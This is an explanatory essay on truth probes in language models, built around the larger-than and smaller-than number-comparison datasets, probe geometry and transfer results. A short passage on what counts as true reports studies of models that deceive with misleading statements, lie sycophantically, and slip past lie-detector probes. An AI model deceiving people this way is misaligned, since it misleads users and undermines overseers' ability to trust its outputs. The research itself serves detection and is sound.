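# Larger-than and smaller-than statements as tests of how language models represent relational truth

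## What truth probes measure and why number comparisons are used to test them

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts from a language model's internal state whether the sentence the model has just processed is true. Researchers build these probes because a model's output is a poor guide to the information inside it. A chatbot can produce a falsehood because it lacks the fact, but it can also produce one when the fact could be read from its internal state. If a single direction in that state separated true sentences from false ones on every topic, anyone with access to the model's internals could use that direction to check its output.

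Researchers disagree about whether such a direction exists, and much of the disagreement is about the sentences used to test for it. Most of these sentences make simple claims about geography or vocabulary, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) added comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", whose truth depends on the relation between two quantities.

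### From a sentence to an activation

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates this with the words "Mike Trout plays for the". To recompute the list for "plays" at each layer, the model uses the previous layer's lists for "Mike", "Trout" and "plays", but not those for "for" and "the", which come later. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. In LLaMA-13B, a model from Meta, an activation has 5,120 entries, each of which is a coordinate of a point in a high-dimensional space.

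Information only moves forward through a sentence, so the activation over the first word cannot reflect how the sentence ends. Only the activation over the last token can reflect the whole sentence, so most researchers read the activation over the closing full stop, usually in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence for this choice by copying activations between runs on true and false versions of a sentence. In two smaller LLaMA-2 models, they found information about the whole statement over the full stop. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, they found it there for sentences about cities but not for Spanish-English translations.

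### Ways of finding a truth direction

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a tool for studying what each layer of a neural network contributes. The version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* is typical. They subtract the average activation of the training set from each activation h, multiply every entry by a weight, and add up the results. A function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) then squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

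p(true) = σ(w · (h − mean))

The list of weights, w, has as many entries as the activation, so it defines a direction in the same space, called the truth direction. The probe classifies activations on one side of the average along this direction as true and those on the other side as false.

The methods compute w differently. Logistic regression starts from labeled sentences and adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. A mass-mean probe sets w to the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. Marks and Tegmark, who introduced the mass-mean probe, were concerned about the geometry of logistic regression. If the model encodes truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not perpendicular, logistic regression tilts its direction to keep the second feature from interfering.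 The tilted direction separates the training sentences cleanly but no longer points along the truth direction. The difference of averages still points along the truth direction, provided the other feature varies independently of truth.

If some other feature is on average higher in true sentences than in false ones, the difference of averages will include that feature along with truth. However, the choice of fitting method makes only a modest difference on new sentences of the kind used in training. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports the highest accuracies for logistic regression and a close relative, the linear support vector machine, and reasonable accuracies for mass-mean probes.

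Contrast-consistent search needs no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from yes-no questions and write out each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One of the two versions must be true and the other false, though nobody tells the method which. They first subtract each group's average activation, so that the bare word "Yes" or "No" leaves less of a trace. Then they search for a direction that makes this penalty small, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two versions:

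(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The first term penalises the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to one. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term pushes one of the two towards zero. The resulting probe splits the questions into two groups but doesn't indicate which group is "yes", so Burns and colleagues scored whichever reading was more accurate. Averaged over ten question sets and five models, the method's accuracy was 71.2 per cent, against 83.7 for logistic regression with labels. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that once the trace of the answer word is gone, the most prominent feature left need not be knowledge. The probe can fit any feature that reliably takes opposite values in the two versions of a question.

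Principal component analysis is a way to visualize activations, not a probe. It finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to the first, and so on, without using any information about which sentences are true. Keeping the first two directions reduces the 5,120-dimensional activations to a flat chart. If true and false sentences form separate clouds on the chart, then truth, or something correlated with it, is among the largest differences between those sentences. The method works best when the sentences are similar in structure. In the interactive charts that Marks and Tegmark published alongside their paper, a set of claims about companies does not separate into true and false clouds, because its sentences follow three templates and the top two components mostly reflect the templates.

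### What counts as true

Marks and Tegmark use "truth" to mean factuality, or whether a declarative statement is true. "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value in their sense because it is an answer rather than a statement. They also exclude deception, such as insincerely telling someone "I like that plan", and compliance, such as a model placing Paris in Egypt when a user asks for a wrong answer.

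Later work on lie detection shows why these limits are needed. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false, which truth probes are not designed to detect. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports probes for Llama-3.3-70B that generalize across five kinds of truth but miss sycophantic lying, where the model says something false to please the user. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models speak as characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and many of the eight probes they tried failed. These findings don't count against claims about factuality, but they do mean that a probe that works on city names or numbers is not yet a lie detector.

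Simple, uncontroversial statements cannot show whether a probe tracks what is true or what most people believe, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge. Number comparisons have the same limitation, since nobody disputes that seventy-four is larger than sixty-one.

### Transfer

A probe can be accurate on new sentences of the kind it was trained on and still fail when those sentences are negated. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a set of probes designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, which were small neural networks rather than linear probes, and trained them on statements about animals, cities, companies and similar topics. The probes were right about 82 per cent of the time on scientific facts, a topic missing from their training data. When Levinstein and Herrmann added "not" to these statements, accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, depending on the layer.

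Guessing would have given about 50. A score well below that means the probes were reading something real in the activations, but something whose link to truth "not" tends to reverse. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed a simple account of it. They approximate the activation of a statement as

(average for the topic) + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G tracks truth in both kinds of sentence, while t_P tracks it in affirmative ones and runs backwards in negated ones. If all the training sentences are affirmative, p is always +1, the two directions appear only as the sum t_G + t_P, and no recipe can pull them apart from that data.

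The standard remedy is to test transfer, which means training a probe on one kind of statement and testing it, unchanged, on another. A feature that happens to correlate with truth in sentences about cities may not do so in sentences about something else, so a probe that still works there is less likely to depend on that feature. For this reason, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) prioritizes transfer over accuracy on the training distribution.

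Some kinds of statement are harder to classify than others, so a probe's accuracy needs a reference point. *How well do truth probes generalise*, a study on the forum LessWrong that covers eight probe recipes and 18 datasets, divides a probe's accuracy on a new dataset by the accuracy of probes trained directly on that dataset. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, also calls for a lower reference point based on how much of the answer can be predicted from the input text alone.

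A model may have a common truth direction even if a probe fails to transfer between datasets, because a narrow training set can produce a probe that mixes truth with something else, as with statements containing "not". Successful transfer doesn't prove that a probe detects truth either, since both datasets may share a confounder. For example, Beijing is closely associated with China, and a Spanish word with its English meaning. A probe that detected only close association would look like a truth probe, because it would transfer from statements about cities to statements about translations.

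### Why comparisons make a different test

To judge "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", a model needs one association: Denver goes with the United States, or at least doesn't go with Vietnam. No such link settles "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". The same two numbers and the same relation word, in the other order, make a true sentence. The model has to get from each number word to a size, set the two sizes against each other in the right order, and match the outcome to the relation word. Burns and colleagues draw a similar line when they set a procedural question, "Is 22+59=237?", beside a factual one, "Are cats mammals?", and Poulis and colleagues build their study around the contrast between retrieving a fact and computing a result. (A model could of course have memorised particular comparisons, so the form of the sentence doesn't guarantee that any computing goes on.)

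Marks and Tegmark include number comparisons partly because they want statements that are uncontroversial, unambiguous and simple enough for the model to understand. They want to test probes on datasets that differ from the training data in both topic and structure, and comparisons cover a different topic from statements about geography or vocabulary. They also want to separate true text from merely likely text. In their Spanish-English sentences, truth has a correlation of 0.95 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns. They describe truth and likelihood as roughly uncorrelated in the comparisons, so a probe that detects plausible wording would be of little use for telling true comparisons from false ones.

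The form of the sentences suggests more advantages, though these are inferences, not aims that Marks and Tegmark set out. The labels are exact without any pruning, whereas one of the two researchers had to go through the list of translations by hand and delete Spanish words with several possible meanings. A few numbers also make many sentences. The 45 numbers in their comparison sets give 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs for each relation word. It seems unlikely that a model has memorised most of these one by one, written out in words, though that is a guess about training data.

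The last advantage of number comparisons is that replacing "larger than" with "smaller than" reverses a statement's truth without adding the word "not". Both versions are affirmative, equally short and equally natural. So if a probe trained on one fails on the other, a faulty treatment of negation can't explain the failure.

### Number size, signed difference and relational truth

A probe that sorts comparisons correctly might be detecting number size (how large a single number is), signed difference (the first number minus the second), or relational truth (whether the relation that the sentence asserts holds). Four sentences are enough to distinguish these possibilities.

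| Statement | Signed difference | Truth value |
|---|---|---|
| Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four | 61 − 74 = −13 | False |
| Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four | 61 − 74 = −13 | True |
| Seventy-four is larger than sixty-one | 74 − 61 = +13 | True |
| Seventy-four is smaller than sixty-one | 74 − 61 = +13 | False |

The first and second rows have the same numbers, order and signed difference, but opposite truth values. If r is +1 for "larger" and −1 for "smaller", and d is the signed difference, the statement is true exactly when r × d is positive.

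In a dataset of only larger-than statements, the relation never changes, so a statement is true exactly when the first number minus the second is positive. A probe that read only this signed difference would be right about every larger-than statement and wrong about every smaller-than one. Even the size of the first number helps predict whether a larger-than statement is true. Across the 1,980 pairs, answering "true" whenever that number is in the upper half of the range is right about three times in four. Marks and Tegmark consider this kind of explanation for their own results. On this explanation, LLaMA-13B has no truth direction but encodes features such as the sizes of numbers and the association between a city and its country, each of which correlates with truth in one dataset. They reject it based on their later experiments.

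A linear probe can also do the subtraction itself. If the activation over the full stop contains both sizes, each along its own direction, the probe can compute the signed difference by giving the first a positive weight and the second a negative weight. It can therefore achieve high accuracy on larger-than statements even if the model carried the two sizes to the end of the sentence without comparing them.

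When the data contain both relation words, a linear probe cannot separate true from false statements by adding one part for the first number, one for the second and one for the relation word. If it scored statements this way, the scores of the first and fourth rows of the table would have the same total as those of the second and third, because each pair contains the same six parts. But the first and fourth statements are false and need scores below the threshold, while the second and third are true and need scores above it, so the totals cannot be equal. A linear probe that does sort all four must therefore rely on some combination of relation word and difference that the model has already computed. Contrast-consistent search has a similar safeguard when each pair consists of a larger-than statement and its smaller-than counterpart, as in Marks and Tegmark's experiments. The signed difference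 is the same in both statements, so a probe that read only that difference would give both the same probability, and the penalty discourages this.

Even then, the combination might be a number-specific feature for "the relation word fits the order of the two sizes", with no connection to whatever the model encodes about Denver. The two look the same in comparisons, so telling them apart requires sentences without numbers.

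## The larger-than and smaller-than datasets and how models' activations separate them

Marks and Tegmark built both datasets from one list of numbers and two templates, "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". The list runs from fifty-one to ninety-nine, written as words, and leaves out sixty, seventy, eighty and ninety, so every number is a tens word followed by a units word. Comparing each of the 45 numbers with the other 44 gives 1,980 statements for each template.

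Each dataset has 1,980 statements, and exactly half of them are true. Swapping the two numbers in a comparison always flips its truth value, so the statements in each dataset form 990 pairs, each with one true member. Every larger-than statement also has a counterpart in the smaller-than dataset, with the same numbers in the same order and the opposite truth value.

A comparison can be plausible without being true. For example, LLaMA-13B assigns a higher probability to the false statement "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to the true statement "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four".

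### Why the list starts at fifty-one

Marks and Tegmark used only numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine so that number size would not dominate their plots. They had found that LLaMA-13B encodes number size along a direction in its activations, but on an uneven scale, with one and ten considerably farther apart than fifty and sixty. A logarithmic scale would have this property, since the natural logarithms of one and ten differ by 2.3 and those of fifty and sixty by only 0.18, though Marks and Tegmark report only that the scale is uneven. If the dataset included small numbers, principal component analysis would mostly show number size. Between fifty-one and ninety-nine, no number is double another, so size varies much less.

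The choice makes the plots readable, but it also flatters truth. With the full range of numbers from one to ninety-nine, the most prominent feature of the same model's activations would be size. (This matters less for a probe trained on labels, which can ignore a prominent feature that doesn't help it.)

Many of the comparisons are also easier than they look, because in 810 of the 990 pairs the two numbers have different tens words, such as "seventy" and "sixty", which settle the order without the units. The units word matters only in the other 18 per cent, such as "Seventy-five is larger than seventy-eight", which would be true without the final "eight".

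### The plots in three sizes of model

The 2023 version of the paper is mainly about LLaMA-13B. The 2024 revision compares versions of LLaMA's successor, LLaMA-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the values set during training).

To plot the two datasets together, Marks and Tegmark first subtract each dataset's average activation from every activation in that dataset. Without this step, the "larger" sentences would be separated from the "smaller" sentences by a constant shift unrelated to truth. They then apply principal component analysis to the combined activations. The resulting chart shows whether the line from false to true statements points the same way in both datasets.

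In LLaMA-2-7B, the statements cluster by surface features, such as whether they contain the word "eighty". About 36 per cent of the statements contain it, and exactly half of those are true, because swapping the numbers keeps the word and flips the truth value. Such clusters therefore carry no information about truth. But in the comments under *How well do truth probes generalise*, one of the two researchers wrote that each dataset on its own looked much the same in 7B as in 13B, and that only the joint plot was degenerate. The post's author recognised the odd 7B picture from their own earlier experiments, but neither of them explained it.

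In the 13B model, activations for true and false statements separate in both datasets, but in opposite directions, so the true larger-than statements lie on the same side as the false smaller-than statements. In the 70B model, both datasets separate along a common direction, with the true statements of both on the same side.

The statements "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" have the same signed difference, x − y, but opposite truth values. In the 13B model, the two statements fall on the same side of the chart, so the feature that separates statements there doesn't depend on the relation word. In the 70B model, they fall on opposite sides, so the common direction must depend on both the numbers and the relation word, as a representation of relational truth would have to.

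Marks and Tegmark suggest, based on these results, that models develop more general abstractions as they grow. In their view, small models represent surface features, large ones represent concepts that may include truth, and those in between represent intermediate concepts such as close association. They add, more tentatively, that a single model may go through a similar sequence from its early layers to its later ones.

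Statements about cities and their negations, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", provide some evidence for that second suggestion. In layer 6 of LLaMA-13B, the plots show no useful structure. In layer 8, the two datasets separate in opposite directions, as the comparisons do, and by layer 10 they separate at right angles. The comparisons still separate in opposite directions at layer 12. Marks and Tegmark use that layer for most of their plots because it is the earliest at which all their datasets show some separation.

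### Two competing features

True and false statements separate in opposite directions across the two datasets in the smaller model, but in a common direction in the larger one. Marks and Tegmark favor an explanation they call misalignment from correlational inconsistency, under which the smaller model may still have a truth direction. On their account, the model encodes one feature that tracks truth in both datasets and another that tracks truth in one dataset and its reverse in the other. Whether the directions are shared or opposite depends on which feature varies more.

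A small calculation shows how. As before, τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and r is +1 for "larger" and −1 for "smaller". Suppose that the first feature has strength a along a direction u, and the second has strength b along a direction v perpendicular to u. After centring, the activation of a statement is roughly

τ·a·u + τ·r·b·v

This has the same form as the equation that Bürger and colleagues use for negation, with the relation word in place of "not". With u as the horizontal axis and v as the vertical axis, the equation places the four groups of statements at the corners of a rectangle. True larger-than statements are at (a, b) and false ones at (−a, −b). True smaller-than statements are at (a, −b) and false ones at (−a, b). Each dataset's true and false groups are at opposite ends of a diagonal, and the angle between the two truth directions has cosine (a² − b²)/(a² + b²).

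| Relative strength | Shape of the rectangle | Angle between truth directions | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| a much greater than b | Wide and flat | Near 0° | Comparisons in LLaMA-2-70B |
| a equal to b | Square | 90° | Cities and their negations in LLaMA-13B, layer 10 |
| b much greater than a | Tall and thin | Near 180° | Comparisons in 13B; cities and their negations in LLaMA-13B, layer 8 |

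For cities, Marks and Tegmark suggest that the second feature may be the association between a city and its country. "Beijing" and "China" are associated in both "The city of Beijing is in China" and "The city of Beijing is not in China", but the first sentence is true and the second is false.

They don't name a counterpart for comparisons, but the signed difference is a natural one. A feature that equals τ for larger-than statements and −τ for smaller-than statements is τ·r, which is always the sign of the signed difference. So if the two-feature account is right, the second feature has to track which of the two numbers is larger. It is still an inference that the model represents this as a difference between two sizes rather than in some other form.

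Marks and Tegmark also consider that a model may have a separate truth feature for each kind of statement, such as one for negations and another for comparisons. The 70B plot is compatible with this, since a feature for the truth of comparisons alone would also separate true from false statements in both datasets along the same direction. The 13B plot is harder to explain this way, because a single comparison feature could not point in opposite directions.

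The more direct evidence for their account comes from the cities dataset. If the truth directions of two opposite datasets are a·u + b·v and a·u − b·v, their average is a·u, and the misleading feature v cancels. A direction computed from cities and their negations together should therefore be closer to truth than one computed from cities alone. In the 2023 version, Marks and Tegmark tested this by adding each direction to LLaMA-13B's activations while the model judged false Spanish-English translations. They measured the probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", which was −0.45 without intervention. Adding the mass-mean direction from cities alone raised this difference to 0.25, and adding the direction from cities and negations raised it to 0.43.

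This supports the account only weakly. When Marks and Tegmark tried to make the model treat true statements as false, the combined direction barely improved on the one from cities alone (0.79 against 0.77). When they tried to make it treat false statements as true, the combined direction worked best at 15 times its standard length, compared with 4 times for the cities direction. By their criterion, a multiple closer to one indicates a better match to the model's truth direction.

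### The absolute-difference axis

In the larger-than plot for LLaMA-13B, the true and false statements form two clouds side by side, both stretched along a different axis from the one that separates them. In the interactive charts that accompany the paper, Marks and Tegmark suggest that this axis represents the absolute difference between the two numbers, which is 13 for sixty-one and seventy-four in either order. The paper describes the axis as the top principal component, so the activations vary more with the size of the difference than with truth.

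The absolute difference between the two numbers can help show whether the model has compared them. It cannot help classify the statements, because swapping the numbers changes the truth value but not the absolute difference. A linear probe can compute the signed difference from the two sizes, but not the absolute difference. As the first number rises from fifty-one to ninety-nine with the second fixed at seventy-four, the absolute difference shrinks and then grows, whereas a weighted sum of the two sizes can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat. If one direction in the activations tracks the absolute difference, the model must have combined the two numbers by layer 12.

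Repeated words could produce a similar pattern, however. Two numbers with the same tens word, such as seventy-five and seventy-eight, are never more than eight apart, and they account for 360 of the 1,980 statements. A feature for "the same word appears twice" would place these statements at one end of the axis. LLaMA-13B's activations do seem to reflect this kind of repetition. In the plot of sentences that join two claims about cities, Marks and Tegmark found that the sentences naming the same country in both halves formed a separate cluster. A repetition feature should split the comparisons into two groups, while a gap feature should spread them out gradually, from a gap of 1 to a gap of 48. Measuring how well position on the axis predicts the gap among pairs with different tens words would help distinguish the two. Marks and Tegmark offer their reading only as a suggestion based on a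 coloured plot.

They were also surprised that close comparisons are no less separated than wide ones. If the model separated true from false larger-than statements by signed difference, "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" (−1) would lie near the boundary, "Fifty-one is larger than ninety-nine" (−48) would lie far from it, and the true and false clouds would meet in the middle. The close comparisons actually differ only in sitting at one end of their respective clouds.

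The second feature in 13B is therefore likely to be a nearly two-valued signal for "the first number is larger", since a quantity that grows with the difference doesn't fit. The model would then represent the order of the numbers along one axis and the size of the gap along another. The only evidence that suggests the first axis represents order rather than truth is that the smaller-than statements separate in the opposite direction.

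In two dimensions, the true and false statements in the smaller-than dataset look less separated than those in the other basic datasets, and adding a third component improves the separation. Marks and Tegmark say they don't know why.

### What the plots can miss

A two-dimensional plot shows only two components. If one captures the gap between the numbers and the other captures their order, a truth feature that ranks third will not appear, and the two datasets will seem to separate in exactly opposite directions even if that feature is fairly strong. The 13B plot therefore doesn't show that truth is absent from the activations.

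To check how much their plots leave out, Marks and Tegmark removed the top few principal components from the LLaMA-13B activations and trained a logistic regression probe on what was left. They found almost no remaining information about truth. But this check cannot reveal a hidden truth feature when applied to one dataset at a time. Among larger-than statements, truth and order always coincide, so the two features add up to a single direction, a·u + b·v, and removing that direction removes both.

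Probes provide a measure independent of the chart. In the two-feature account, a probe trained on larger-than statements gives true smaller-than statements a score proportional to a² − b², so it should get nearly all of them wrong if order is the stronger feature and nearly all of them right if truth is. In the published figures that Garg collects, such probes have an accuracy of 0.07 in 13B and 0.55 in 70B. The 13B result is consistent with the chart. The 70B result is close to chance, which suggests that the two features are more evenly balanced in that model than one would expect from a shared direction on the chart.

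The evidence also comes from one family of models, all released by Meta in 2023. For the first version of the paper, Marks and Tegmark checked that many of their results seemed to hold in LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B, which belong to the same family. Three sizes give limited evidence about scale, and because the statements are so simple, a change seen between 13B and 70B might occur at different sizes for harder comparisons.

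### Related results on later models

The plots would be easy to repeat on a newer model, since Marks and Tegmark's code is public and accepts models from Hugging Face. The most similar later studies are about facts and negation. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that truth probes still transfer well between factual datasets in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the base version of Mistral-7B, probes trained on five other datasets correctly classified 94 per cent of the statements about cities.

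Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, examines the geometry more directly. He wrote facts in four forms, affirmative or negated and true or false, and ran them through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. A direction fitted to the affirmative statements ranked a random true statement above a random false one 98 per cent of the time when both were affirmative, and 8 per cent when both were negated. The truth directions for the two kinds of statement had a cosine of −0.415, an angle of about 115 degrees. In the rectangle model, that would make the reversing feature about one and a half times as strong as the common one.

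Vicidomini also found the largest component of the differences between true and false sentences, using affirmative and negated pairs together. This component aligned almost perfectly with the reversing feature (cosine 0.96) and hardly at all with the common one (0.16). Yet the common direction, fitted to both kinds of statement, still ranked true negated statements above false ones 95 per cent of the time. So truth remains easy to read in this model even though a feature that reverses between datasets dominates the variation. The 13B plot of number comparisons does not rule out the same situation.

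Negation is still a different test from comparison, because a model can recall the facts being negated. Vicidomini's other main result, that 14 small models arrange their truth directions for different kinds of fact in similar ways, is also based on recalled facts. He ends with a preregistered prediction about whether that arrangement extends to statements whose truth a model has to compute.

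## Transfer between number comparisons and simple facts

Well before Vicidomini made his prediction, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons and tested them on facts that a model only has to recall. Probes trained on both larger-than and smaller-than statements did very well on Spanish-English translations, but probes trained on larger-than statements alone failed on smaller-than ones. An account of what these probes detect has to explain both results.

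### Training on comparisons, testing on translations

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on four sets of true and false statements: city statements alone, city statements with their negations, larger-than statements alone, and larger-than with smaller-than statements. They fitted each probe to a random 80 per cent of its training set, then scored it on eleven datasets, including negated translations, pairs of city claims joined by "and" or "or", and three messier collections from other researchers.

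They fitted logistic regression and mass-mean probes to all four sets, and used contrast-consistent search only on the two sets that contain opposites, because that method needs pairs. When testing the mass-mean probe on new statements of the kind used in training, they adjusted its direction for how the other features in the training data vary together, which made it about as accurate as logistic regression. For other datasets they omitted the adjustment because the plain difference of averages transferred better. They also centred the activations and gave the probes no adjustable threshold.

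In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, probes trained on both comparison sets correctly classified more than 95 per cent of the translations, whichever method was used to train the probes. The mass-mean probe scored 97 per cent in both models, according to the published figures that Garg collects. In the 2023 version of the paper, probes trained only on comparisons scored at least 92 per cent in the original LLaMA-13B.

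Transfer between number comparisons and simple facts is better evidence for a truth direction than transfer from cities to translations. A feature for close association could explain the transfer from cities to translations. But "sixty-one" and "seventy-four" are just as closely associated in a true comparison as in a false one, so a probe trained on comparisons should not learn to detect association. Nor should it learn to detect plausible wording, which is roughly uncorrelated with truth in the comparisons. Shared vocabulary doesn't explain the transfer either, since Garg's text-only classifier performs at chance on it. The probe could still be detecting whether most people would accept a statement, rather than whether it is true.

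Marks and Tegmark also tested likelihood directly by training probes on 10,000 snippets of text generated by LLaMA-13B, each ending in either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token. These probes did well on translations, where true sentences are nearly always more probable, but worse than chance on some datasets where false sentences are more probable. In a forum comment, Marks reported that the correlation between truth and LLaMA-2-70B's probabilities was −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations.

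They found prompting to be a surprisingly weak baseline, even after choosing the best of several prompts and setting the cut-off so that half the answers came out as "true". Each prompt showed the model labeled examples from a dataset, and the model then labeled the remaining statements. In the 2023 version, they took the gap between probes and prompting to suggest that features other than truth influence the model's answers.

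Adding opposite statements to the training data raised average accuracy on the other datasets. For cities, most of the gain came from negated translations, so it may show only that a probe classifies sentences containing "not" more accurately after training on such sentences. The gain from adding smaller-than statements to larger-than ones is harder to explain this way, because neither set resembles the other datasets in structure. Marks and Tegmark interpret this gain as support for their two-feature account, in which opposite statements cancel the misleading feature.

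### Where transfer fails

Probes transfer worst between statements that look almost the same. The table gives the accuracy of mass-mean probes in Garg's collection, where 0.50 is chance.

| Training set | Test set | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger-than and smaller-than | Translations | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Larger-than | Smaller-than | 0.07 | 0.55 |
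| Cities | Negated cities | 0.75 | 0.37 |

In the 13B model, an accuracy of 0.07 means the probe classified almost all the statements backwards, as a probe that tracked the signed difference would. In the 70B model, an accuracy of 0.55 on 1,980 statements is about 100 more correct answers than guessing would give.

As model size increases from 13B to 70B, transfer between the comparison sets improves from nearly complete inversion to chance, while transfer from cities to their negations drops from well above chance to below it. Marks and Tegmark found that probes generalize better in larger models on average, and they link this to larger models representing more abstract concepts, such as truth. The drop on negated cities doesn't fit that explanation. Marks and Tegmark list as an open question why mass-mean probes trained on cities and negated cities did poorly in the 70B model when those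 trained on both comparison sets did well.

The choice of layer may be part of the explanation. In LLaMA-2-13B, as in the original LLaMA-13B, the truth directions for statements about cities and for their negations start out opposite, then become perpendicular, and line up by layer 15. Transfer accuracy measured at one layer could therefore be quite different a few layers earlier or later.

### A toy model of the inversion

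The rectangle from the previous section can show what a probe should score on each group. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose truth has strength a = 1 in the activations and the sign of the difference has strength b = 2. Each statement then has two coordinates, truth first and difference second.

A mass-mean probe trained on larger-than statements alone uses the average true statement, (1, 2), minus the average false one, (−1, −2). This gives (2, 4), which points in the same direction as (1, 2). The probe scores a statement by multiplying its coordinates by those of (1, 2) and adding the products. A true larger-than statement at (1, 2) scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, but a true smaller-than statement at (1, −2) scores 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −3, so the probe classifies it as false.

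| Statement | Coordinates | Score, trained on larger-than only | Score, trained on both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| True larger-than | (1, 2) | +5 | +1 |
| False larger-than | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| True smaller-than | (1, −2) | −3 | +1 |
| False smaller-than | (−1, 2) | +3 | −1 |

The −3 is the value of a² − b² from the previous section. If a and b were equal, the score would be zero, and the answer would depend on whatever else varies in the activations.

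Training the probe on both larger-than and smaller-than statements cancels the difference coordinate, just as training on both cities and their negations cancels the misleading feature there. The average true statement is (1, 0) and the average false one is (−1, 0), so the probe's direction lies entirely along the truth coordinate.

This cancellation doesn't depend on reducing the signed difference to its sign. Across the full datasets, true larger-than statements have an average signed difference of about +17 and false ones about −17. For smaller-than statements the figures are exactly reversed, because both sets contain the same ordered pairs. The average is therefore zero for true and false statements alike once the sets are combined. (On a random 80 per cent of the statements it is only close to zero.)

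However, combining the two sets would not cancel a number-specific feature for "the relation word fits the order of the two sizes", because that feature tracks truth in both. Transfer to translations tests whether the direction consists only of this feature. If it did, it should be useless for deciding whether "fruta" means "goat", so the 97 per cent result suggests that part of the direction is common to number comparisons and translations.

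The model also shows how a probe could invert on smaller-than statements and still work on translations. If translations don't vary along the difference axis, the difference part of the probe's direction adds only noise, and the truth part can still separate true translations from false ones. Marks and Tegmark did find that the probe trained on both comparison sets was more accurate on translations than the one trained on larger-than statements alone. So a probe that scores well on a distant topic may still rely on the signed difference.

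The published accuracies allow a rough estimate of the relative strengths of a and b. Suppose that the remaining variation in the scores follows a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, and that each probe correctly classifies about 99 per cent of new statements of its own kind. An accuracy of 0.07 then implies that b is about 2.1 times a, and an accuracy of 0.55 implies that b is about 0.95 times a. For cities and their negations, the ratio of b to a would be about 0.7 in 13B and 1.2 in 70B. These estimates are sensitive to the assumed 99 per cent. At 99.9 per cent, the ratio for comparisons in 13B drops from 2.1 to 1.7.

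### Why the 70B plot and the 70B probe disagree

The principal component plot for LLaMA-2-70B shows a shared direction, which under the toy model should mean that truth is much stronger than the signed difference. An accuracy of 0.55 is hard to reconcile with this shared direction.

One possible reason is that many features reverse between the two datasets. In true larger-than statements, the first number averages about 83.5 and the second 66.5, and in true smaller-than statements these averages are swapped. The model could encode the size of the first number, the size of the second, their order and the individual number words along separate directions. A mass-mean probe trained on larger-than statements would then include a small component of each.

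Suppose that truth has strength 3 and that nine reversing features each have strength 1. A plot of the top components ranks features individually, so it could show both datasets separating along truth, which varies the most. But the larger-than probe adds up all ten features, so it gives a true smaller-than statement a score of 3² − 9 × 1² = 0, which is no better than chance. If this explanation is right, the 70B model has a strong common direction, and training on larger-than statements alone is a poor way to find it.

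A less favorable possibility is that the accuracy of 0.55 averages over two groups of statements. If the reversing part of the score grows with the gap between the numbers, the probe would get close comparisons right and wide ones wrong. Breaking the accuracy down by gap would settle this, and the necessary code and datasets are public. Directly measuring the angle between the two mass-mean directions in 70B would also help, since both explanations predict that it is close to 90 degrees in the full activation space, despite how it looks in the plot.

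### From facts to comparisons

Transfer from recalled facts to number comparisons is also informative, because a probe trained only on recalled facts cannot have learned about number size. Marks wrote early on, in a comment on the LessWrong study of eight probe recipes and 18 datasets, that probes in LLaMA-2-13B seemed to transfer better among datasets of recalled facts, such as cities and translations, than between those datasets and the larger-than set.

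That study, from 2024, is the broadest test of transfer that includes number comparisons. Its author trained about 1,500 probes on the chat version of LLaMA-2-13B, one for each combination of recipe, dataset and layer, using ten layers and 400 training questions per probe. Probes from the first few layers did badly. From layer 13 on, 36 per cent of the probes recovered more than 80 per cent of the accuracy available on the datasets they had not been trained on. The best one, a difference of averages from layer 21, recovered about 93 per cent. It was trained on encyclopedia entries from a topic-sorting dataset, not on statements about numbers or cities.

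The datasets nevertheless clustered by the paper they came from, and probes transferred better within a cluster than between clusters. Each paper phrases its questions in its own way, so some of what the probes learn is probably tied to format. The datasets from *The Geometry of Truth* did worse than Marks expected, both as training data and as tests.

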